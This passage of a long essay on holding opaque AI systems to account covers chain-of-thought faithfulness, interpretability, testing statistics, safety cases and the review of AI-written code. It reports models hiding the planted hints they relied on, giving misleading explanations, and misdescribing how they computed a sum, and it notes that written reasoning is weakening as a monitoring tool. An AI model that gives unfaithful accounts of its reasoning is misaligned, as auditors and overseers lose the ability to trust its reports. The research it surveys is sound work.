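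DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the hints and how the researchers judged the reasoning.

Young's results depended heavily on how the responses were judged. He classified the same responses in two ways. One method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The other used a single language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 97.3% and the second 53.9%. Such a gap can arise when the reasoning mentions the professor's opinion and then offers what looks like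 an independent argument for the same answer. The investigator of the braking function could face the same difficulty if the model's reasoning mentions the comment about the sensor module without showing whether it made a difference.

In their reasoning, the models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time, but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. A rougher count based on keywords found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that stores only its model's answers therefore loses most of this evidence.

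Even with an acknowledgement rate of 70%, an omission is hard to interpret. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the comment caused the missing delay, and that the comment appears in the reasoning 70% of the time when it was the cause and never otherwise. If it doesn't appear, the probability that it was the cause falls from 50% to 23%. With a rate of 25%, the probability falls only to 43%, so the investigator learns very little.

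These experiments may not be a good guide to ordinary failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they work only if a planted cue can mislead the model, which is becoming less common as models improve. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that unfaithful reasoning may still help people detect misbehaviour. That is a good reason to monitor it while a system is running, since a monitor that catches most problems is valuable. But an accident investigator needs the reason for one particular output.

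OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors need techniques beyond reading it.

Changes in how companies build models could make written reasoning even less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal numbers through the same layers several times so that it can do more computation between one written word and the next. Some experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard.

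### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test whether a model's explanation helps predict its other decisions, instead of using planted hints. In one of their tasks, a model classifies a patient as having heart disease or not, based on a description, and generates an explanation. A second model predicts how the first will classify a patient who differs in one or two details, such as age, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation names the factors that mattered, the second prediction should be right more often.

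They measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A score of 100% would mean the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean they were misleading.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases involving health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped on average, removing between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

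GPT-5.2 produced one of these misleading explanations for a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. An auditor who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that the model would again choose to continue straight.

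Even explanations that help predict a model's behavior may not draw on anything inside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score for predictive value fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 family. The original explanations scored higher in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged access to how they work. That seems reasonable, but the differences are small. Most of the predictive value came from information an outsider could have supplied after seeing only the question and the answer.

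*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar finding with older models. Both people and language models were better at predicting a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions after reading its explanations. But reasoning that the model wrote before answering was no more useful than a justification it wrote afterwards. For the weaker of two language models acting as predictors, accuracy improved by an average of 30.2 percentage points with the reasoning and 31.5 with the justification. For the stronger one, it improved by 14.9 and 15.6 points. The justification cannot have contributed to the answer, because the model had already answered when it wrote the justification. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model without describing how the model reached its answer.

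Mayne and colleagues warn that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. An investigator can still use the method on a single failure by making small changes to the input that caused it and comparing the new outputs with those the explanation implies.

### How a model added 36 and 59

To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need some independent knowledge of what happened inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95.

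The model added the two numbers by following two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate was about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 was 95. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, which it had not used. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens.

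The schoolbook method gives the right answer to every sum, so if the model also adds correctly, its explanation will predict every answer and still be false. This matters when the model makes a mistake. Someone who believes the explanation might expect errors mainly in sums that require carrying. But the two-path method can also fail on 31 + 54, which requires none. If the estimate is 91 instead of 85, the answer will be 95, the nearest number ending in 5. An engineer who chose her tests based on the model's explanation could easily miss this kind of error.

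Lindsey and colleagues could not read the two paths directly from the weights, because most units in a neural network take part in many unrelated tasks. They trained a more readable replacement, with 30 million components called features, to imitate part of the original. Many features respond to something people can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". For a given input, the researchers then graphed which features affected which others and removed the connections that contributed little.

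The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it against the original. One graph, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, its answer changed to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation, because they changed the supposed cause and observed the expected effect.

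However, Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried. Even their successful examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, and it does not explain why the original attends to some words more than others. The researchers also chose examples that had worked, and they say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

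One good example may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model *can* reason in a certain way, but an accident investigator can't choose which case to examine. If the method works as often on failures as it did on the inputs that Lindsey and colleagues tried, an investigator with one failure has about a three in four chance of learning little from the method.

### Models that people can read

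Engineers can also avoid the problem by using a model that people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If a second program explains an opaque model, its explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that was always right could replace the model. With a readable model, people can read the actual calculation that produces the output.

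Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe a model as readable if a person can work through its calculation herself, explain each of its parts and follow how it reaches a decision. A formula that adds up a few weighted factors can meet this standard, but one with thousands of factors would not. The two-weight braking network also meets it.

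Lima and colleagues also cite Rudin's criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Suppose the obstacle detector misses a broken-down van, and the map highlights the van. The engineers then know that the van affected the output, but not why the detector failed to treat it as an obstacle.

One of Rudin's examples of a readable model is an alternative to COMPAS, the program that ProPublica audited. Her example predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, this is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check whether the court has his age and record right. Because he can see that the model counts his sex against him, he can also object that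 this is unfair.

This comparison is good evidence against using an opaque model to predict arrests, but much weaker evidence against using one to detect obstacles. An arrest predictor uses a few meaningful inputs, such as age and previous offences, and nobody can predict arrests very accurately. The colour values in a camera image mean almost nothing individually, and engineers can't write three rules about them that recognise a van.

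Engineers can still make part of the system readable. A neural model could estimate the distance to an obstacle, and a written rule could use the formula 1.5v + v²/12 to determine when to brake. If the car braked late, an investigator could tell from the log whether the estimate or the rule was wrong. If it was the estimate, he might never learn why, but he would know the model was at fault and could ask its developers how they had tested it.

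A similar division is possible for language models. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short program, which a computer runs to get the answer. The program is faithful by construction, because running it produced the answer. The model may still have mistranslated the question for reasons nobody can discover, but a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the program with the question. The method does not work for questions too open-ended to express as a program.

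### Using explanations that may be unfaithful

Many companies will keep using opaque models, many of which will produce explanations that may not be faithful. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, argue that auditors should treat these explanations as testimony even if the model made them up after the fact. They reason that a forum, in Bovens's sense, judges the explanation it is given rather than inner processes it can't observe. They call the AI system a "proxy actor", but they don't claim that it is a person or deserves blame. They hope to learn from its explanations how people trained and configured it.

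Researchers further trained three fairly small models on short statements of social norms. One version of each model was trained on ordinary norms about fairness, and another on norms rewritten to favour self-interest. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that an unqualified candidate had got a job through favouritism, and sorted the models' stated reasons into categories.

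The original version of Meta's LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of the sampled responses and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the self-interested norms, it gave self-interested reasons in 85%, and the phrase "protect reputation" appeared in nearly 10%. An auditor who noticed such a pattern would have good reason to ask what data the company had used and who had approved it. Of the other two models, Alibaba's Qwen mostly continued to cite moral principles, and Mistral's Pixtral gave many incoherent responses.

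The same experiment shows a problem with treating a model's explanations as testimony. When the researchers added an instruction to be honest and fair, all sampled LLaMA responses cited moral principles, including those from the version trained on self-interested norms. The opposite instruction made the original version give self-interested reasons 85% of the time. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore change the model's stated reasons without changing its weights. Each percentage comes from only about 20 responses, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the norms from that of the writing style in the training data.

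"Testimony" is also a misleading word for a model's explanation of itself. A forum that hears a programmer's testimony can question her and impose consequences if she lies. It can question a model too, but it can't impose consequences on it. In Bovens's terms, the company is still the actor. The model's explanation is closer to an exhibit, like the car's log, and the company should have to explain how it was produced and why anyone should believe it.

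Lima and colleagues worry that explanations will help companies avoid that duty. People often decide whom to blame by considering the reasons behind an action, so if an algorithm appears to give reasons, they may blame it instead of its developers. Explanations can also make the people subject to a decision seem responsible for it. Suppose a rejected loan applicant reads in a bank's automated explanation that she would have received the loan if she had offered more collateral. This suggests that she controlled the outcome, but she may have nothing else to offer, and she had no influence over how the system weighs collateral. A company could exploit both effects. Lima and colleagues therefore prefer readable models to explanations added afterwards, and want regulation to stop developers from escaping responsibility. They also note, more briefly, that the people who operate such systems may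 take blame that belongs to the developers.

Three of the researchers later tested part of this prediction in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, simple explanations made no difference to how much people blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. This counts against the claim that explanations shift blame to the algorithm, at least when the explanations are simple. The researchers did not measure how much participants blamed the people subject to the decisions, so the worry about the loan applicant remains untested.

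Participants did, however, blame the developers and users more when the system's explanation included an openly discriminatory reason, such as the person's race or gender. Companies therefore have an incentive to leave such reasons out of the explanations, and they usually choose how the explanations are generated. An outsider can check for omissions by resubmitting altered applications, as Herbert could have done with April's, but only if the company gives her access to the system.

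## Can testing, proof or process records replace inspection?

Resubmitting an altered application is a test, and an engineer can run millions of tests on software without reading any of its weights. She may also be able to prove that the software can't fail in certain ways, or show investigators the records of how her team built it. Any of these might give her good reasons for releasing software that nobody can read. How good those reasons are depends on how low the software's failure rate must be.

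### How much testing is enough?

Suppose software fails with the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a run became implausibly lucky. If they draw the line at a 5% chance, the largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

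p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because software with a failure rate of 3/n would fail at least once in 95% of such test runs. It does not mean that the true failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

Testing is good enough for many purposes. A carmaker that wants to show that its detector misses no more than one broken-down vehicle in 100,000 needs 300,000 encounters without a miss, which is expensive but possible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This is much harder to show by testing, because it would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. The requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about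 a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. The wait depends on the number of inputs, so it can be shorter for systems that receive few. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 16 months. But testing at that speed saves no time for a flight-control system, which handles ten or more inputs every second, or for a car's camera, which is no slower.

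Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one of the programs that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

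They also argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. She could conclude that it will probably last a million hours only if she had believed nearly that before the test. For very demanding requirements, then, testing mostly confirms confidence that people already had for other reasons.

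This arithmetic doesn't depend on what is inside the software, so it applies equally to a written program and a neural model. Nobody has shown by testing alone that the written programs in airliners meet the requirement either. But the people who approved those programs also had readable code as a source of confidence, which a neural model doesn't provide.

### Proving a car safe before people buy it

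*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

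Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim. A carmaker can therefore measure its cars' injury rate well before their death rate.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure silly. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could justify allowing the cars onto the roads in large numbers. Jones's calculation assumes they are already there. Aviation regulators face the same problem. They know from accident statistics that most large airliners turned out to be safe, but when they certify a new type they have to judge whether it will be a rare exception.

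The engineer who approves a car for sale therefore can't wait for evidence about deaths, because that evidence will come from her customers and the people around them. If someone dies in the first year, she can't defend her decision with a death rate that nobody could have known. She needs another argument, and investigators can reasonably expect her to have had it when she approved the car.

### What the formula takes for granted

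The number of tests needed does not depend on how many camera images are possible, just as a pollster who interviews 1,000 voters learns as much about a large country as about a small one. Jonathan Bartlett's count of possible images in Mind Matters, a number with almost 15 million digits, therefore does not show that no amount of testing is enough. Nearly all of those images are coloured static that no camera on a road will ever record. Testers who choose images at random from the roads where people will drive the car are sampling from its actual use.

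Bartlett's conclusion holds in a weaker form, because even a million images is a small sample for this purpose. A detector that passed a million independent tests could still misread three images in every million, which is one every nine hours at ten images per second. A single misread image need not cause a crash, since the next one arrives a tenth of a second later. But images from the same drive are not independent trials, so the 100 images taken during ten seconds behind a lorry provide little more information than one.

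The formula also gives only an average. Suppose one broken-down vehicle in a million is an overturned lorry, and the detector misses every overturned lorry. A test with 300,000 vehicles will probably not include one. The detector will then pass, and its true failure rate of one in a million is a tenth of the one in 100,000 that the carmaker wanted to show. The engineer has met her target, but the car will hit every overturned lorry in its path. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software typically fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events, so engineers can't find its limits by gradually increasing the load, as they might with a brake pad.

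The failure rate also has to stay the same, and a software update can change it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that testing can give confidence in a fix only if the software is run for a long time afterwards. With a written program, reviewers may be able to show that a change affects only one function, so the earlier tests of everything else still count. Engineers who retrain a neural model can't show this by comparing the old and new weights.

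New conditions cause the same difficulty. The two-weight braking network could brake on time for a billion miles below 36 m/s, and that would be no evidence of how it brakes at 40 m/s. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Strigini accepts that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and that this is normally wrong. He defends the calculation because it shows whether a claim would hold even in the best possible circumstances, and many claims would not.

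### A published driving record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, on surface streets in five American urban areas. This is just under Kalra and Paddock's bound of 275 million miles.

However, the record includes the death of a motorcyclist, who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). With one death, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) points out that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The national death rate is also a poor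 standard for city taxis, since it includes motorways and country roads.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a gap far too large to be luck. Waymo's researchers chose the methods, but they published the underlying data, and outsiders have made their own comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.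 *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) appeared before the IIHS study, but its title still seems to be right about deaths.

Some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports this objection and a warning from the insurance institute's president that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change safety on today's roads. The average human-driven car is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the taxis, but an attentive driver in a new car may be the better standard for judging whether Waymo's engineers took enough care.

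The record covers years of driving, but Waymo approves each new version of the software separately. Its cars added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If a new version had to start from zero, it would need more than 16 months at that pace to reach 275 million miles. Even hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would handle construction sites on freeways. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how the cars operated around those sites, although federal data listed no such crashes in Phoenix.

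A crash also doesn't necessarily mean that the software failed. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* examined 38 Waymo crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that led to an alleged injury or set off an airbag. The reviewer thought only one was clearly Waymo's fault and 34 were mostly or entirely the fault of others. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which makes sense for measuring the effect on road safety, but investigators who want to assign blame still have to examine each crash.

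### Adding a second detector

Engineers sometimes hope to avoid long tests by multiplying small probabilities. Suppose two teams separately train camera-based detectors, and each detector misses one van in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors will miss the same van only once in a million. Testers could then measure each detector's error rate on several thousand vans without having to observe a joint failure.

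But suppose that 1% of vans are in thick fog, where each detector misses one van in ten, and that neither detector misses any in clear air. Each still misses one van in 1,000 overall. If their misses within the fog are independent, both detectors miss the same van once in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate we get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Littlewood and Strigini cite this effect, along with the tendency of different programmers to make similar mistakes, to explain why separately written versions of a program improved reliability in experiments by much less than they would have if they had failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at the failure rates that matter, because observing enough joint failures would require the same impossibly long test. A second detector may well be worth having, but engineers can't assume that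 it fails independently of the first and multiply the two error rates.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover cases that nobody will ever test. As a small example, the algebra comparing the two-weight network with the written braking rule showed, without anyone driving the car, that the network brakes no later than the rule at any of the infinitely many speeds between 0 and 36 m/s.

The proof concerns two formulas, though, not the physical car, so it remains correct even if the car crashes. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. The network starts to brake at 74 m, so the car hits the van at about 7 m/s.

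The philosopher James Fetzer made this objection to program verification in general in 1988. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, like a triangle. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee what a physical process will do. The proof covers a model of the machine, and only observation can show that the machine fits the model. Littlewood and Strigini similarly say that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. They add that a proof can contain mistakes, and that finding one does not show whether the software is good or bad. In other kinds of engineering, designers add a safety margin in case the model doesn't match reality. Engineers can do the same for braking distance by assuming a deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 6. Much software has no quantity to which they could add a margin.

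Proof can greatly reduce what an engineer has to take on trust, though Fetzer was right that it can't provide a complete guarantee. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof did not yet give practically complete assurance for any software problem. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C code, met its specification. They explicitly assumed that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Anyone who relies on seL4 therefore has a short list of assumptions to defend, and outsiders know which ones to challenge.

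Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such formal proofs are practical only for systems designed to suit them. Camera-based neural networks suit them poorly. Each max(0, x) unit can be on or off, so a proof about a network with 300 such units might have to consider up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although a well-designed solver can rule out huge numbers of cases together. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used such a solver to verify properties of networks of that size that advised aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network would not advise a turn if the other aircraft was far enough away. They also showed that the general problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

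Those networks had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so the researchers could say exactly what they wanted to prove. With a camera, stating the requirement is often the harder problem. Nobody can define in pixel values which images contain a van, which is why the detector has to be trained. Researchers usually settle for proving that a network's answer to one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Later tools can do this for much larger networks than those of 2017. Such a proof shows that slight sensor noise won't make the detector miss the van in that image, but it doesn't cover the same van seen from another angle.

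Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by proving a property of the written code around a network. Suppose the car calculates both the network's braking distance and the rule's, and uses whichever is longer. It then never brakes later than the rule requires, whatever the network's weights are, so retraining can't invalidate the proof. When the distance to the van comes from a camera, however, the proof holds only if the camera's network detected the van.

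### Tracing requirements and covering code

Standards for safety-critical software rely heavily on records of how it was developed. DO-178C (2011), the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do and requires more evidence at the higher levels. It does not require a measured failure rate.

DO-178C requires developers to link each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement. These links led from the late braking to the line without the delay term. They could also have prevented the crash, because a test based on the requirement would have shown that the car braked at 33.3 m instead of 63.3 m.

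The standard also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercise. At lower levels, the tests need only run every statement. At the highest level, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the car brakes when an obstacle is close and the driver is not already steering around it, testers need at least three cases: one in which both conditions are true, and one in which each is false while the other is true. If no test reaches a piece of code, a requirement or a test may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

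Coverage can't reveal missing code. A single test is enough to run the faulty line, which compares the distance with v²/12, and the coverage report would be the same if the formula included the delay. This weakness is tolerable in ordinary programs because different situations often run different parts of the code, so testers must at least consider many situations to reach full coverage.

Coverage loses most of its value with neural models. The two-weight network is one line of arithmetic, so a test at any speed covers all of it. A large network runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, whether it shows an empty road or an overturned lorry. The network responds differently because of its weights, which are numbers rather than branches in the code. Researchers have suggested counting how many of a network's units the tests switch on and off. But in the two-weight network,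 tests at 10 m/s and 20 m/s put the second unit in both states and still miss the failure at 40 m/s.

Traceability also becomes much coarser. A reviewer can trace the requirement for timely braking to a whole set of weights, but not to particular weights within the set. He can instead trace the requirement to the recordings, the recordings to the training run, and the training run to the version in the car.

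Even an excellent process record is limited evidence that the software is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence a method's past successes justify. If the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, that is 90%. The remaining 10% chance of missing the target is large if the target is one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. Combining a good process with a long run of successful tests increases confidence, but not dramatically.

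Other standards reflect the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Process records are better evidence about people. They can show that a team looked for the known hazards, used suitable data and had someone independent review its work, which all matter when deciding whether anyone was negligent. Kroll thinks outsiders should be sceptical of poorly documented software that significantly affects people.

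### Records for software that people train

Aviation and car-safety bodies have been adapting these methods to trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Developers first define the conditions in which the model will operate. They then have to show that their data represent those conditions, that they controlled the training, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. Finally, they verify the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft, because converting it for different hardware can change its outputs.

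For the braking network, a written range such as "0 to 45 m/s" would probably have exposed the lack of recordings above 36 m/s. Gaps are harder to find in camera images. A team can list rain, fog, night and snow and collect data for each, but might not think to list overturned lorries.

The four main documents differ in what they ask a developer to produce, and in how settled they are:

| Document | Field | Main demand | Status |
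|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Aviation, for systems that assist people or work alongside them | Evidence about operating conditions, data, training and performance on new data | Second issue of the guidance in March 2024; formal proposal for consultation in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Aircraft and air traffic systems | A development process for products that contain trained models, which regulators could accept for certification | Still in draft in 2025 |
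| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Safety requirements for AI components, management of data, and an argument that the requirements are met | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including driverless cars | A complete safety case, with independent assessment | First edition in 2020, third in 2023 |

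The two aviation documents most resemble DO-178C, because they mainly describe a process and the evidence each step should produce. An investigator can check for that evidence. If a developer was supposed to compare its data with its operating conditions and has no record of doing so, someone failed to do a specific job. But a developer could complete every step and still have a model that misses overturned lorries, and there is not yet a long history of projects to show how often that happens.

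### Arguing that a system is safe

UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a single development method or a number of test miles. Similarly, Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether a version of its software is safe enough, and that its published crash record serves a different purpose.

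A safety case for the braking system might include these claims:

- **The car never brakes later than the written rule requires.** The evidence is a proof, for a program that uses the longer of the two distances.
- **The car can slow at 6 m/s² wherever the system is active.** The evidence is a series of brake tests, together with a rain sensor that switches the system to a longer distance.
- **The detector misses no more than one broken-down vehicle in 100,000.** The evidence is 300,000 encounters without a miss.
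- **Those encounters resemble the ones that customers' cars will have.** The evidence is a record of where and when the team collected them.

An outsider can read and challenge every part of this argument without being able to read the detector. She might accept the proof, ask how quickly the rain sensor responds, and then find that the team collected all 300,000 encounters in summer. That would cast doubt on the last claim, leaving the claim about the detector, which depends on it, unsupported. She would then have a good reason to delay the release and would know who should have noticed the problem.

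A safety case therefore restores much of what people lose when they can't inspect the software. It contains written human reasons that named people can answer for. But these are reasons to believe that the car is safe in general. When the detector misses a particular van in ordinary daylight, the safety case won't explain why, even if its argument was sound.

A safety case can be a bad argument that nobody seriously examined. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and they treated that record as a reason not to look for faults. The people who should have checked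 their work did not do so.

UL 4600 is meant to guard against this. It requires someone independent to assess the safety case, and it calls for developers to keep measuring after release whether the case's claims are true. If customers' cars begin to miss one broken-down vehicle in 20,000, the claim that they miss one in 100,000 is false, whatever the tests showed. The engineer who signed the safety case may have had good reasons at the time, but once she has seen the new figure, she needs a new reason to leave the cars on the road.

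## Who answers for code that a neural model wrote?

An engineer who signs a safety case for a neural obstacle detector can't read the detector, however careful she is. But if she asks a language model to write a braking function, she can read the code, even if nobody ever learns why the model wrote it that way. If she signs without reading it, she can't blame the opacity of the model's weights, because she or her employer decided that she wouldn't read the code.

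Many engineers now face this decision. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, and Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both companies sell coding models, and neither percentage measures how closely anyone read the code. Outsiders can establish only a minimum level of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting) contained traces of AI use.

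Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is an extreme case. AI agents translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. If the new version is about as long as the old one, an engineer reading 300 lines an hour for six hours a day would need almost 300 working days to read it. Whoever approved it must have relied mainly on something other than reading the code. This is easier with a port, because anyone can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Most new code has no older version to compare it with.

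### Reading the code before signing

Signing for code has traditionally rested on somebody having read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

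The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, for every 100 pull requests the teams produced before the change, roughly 11 had no human reviewer. They later produced 310, of which about 99 had none.

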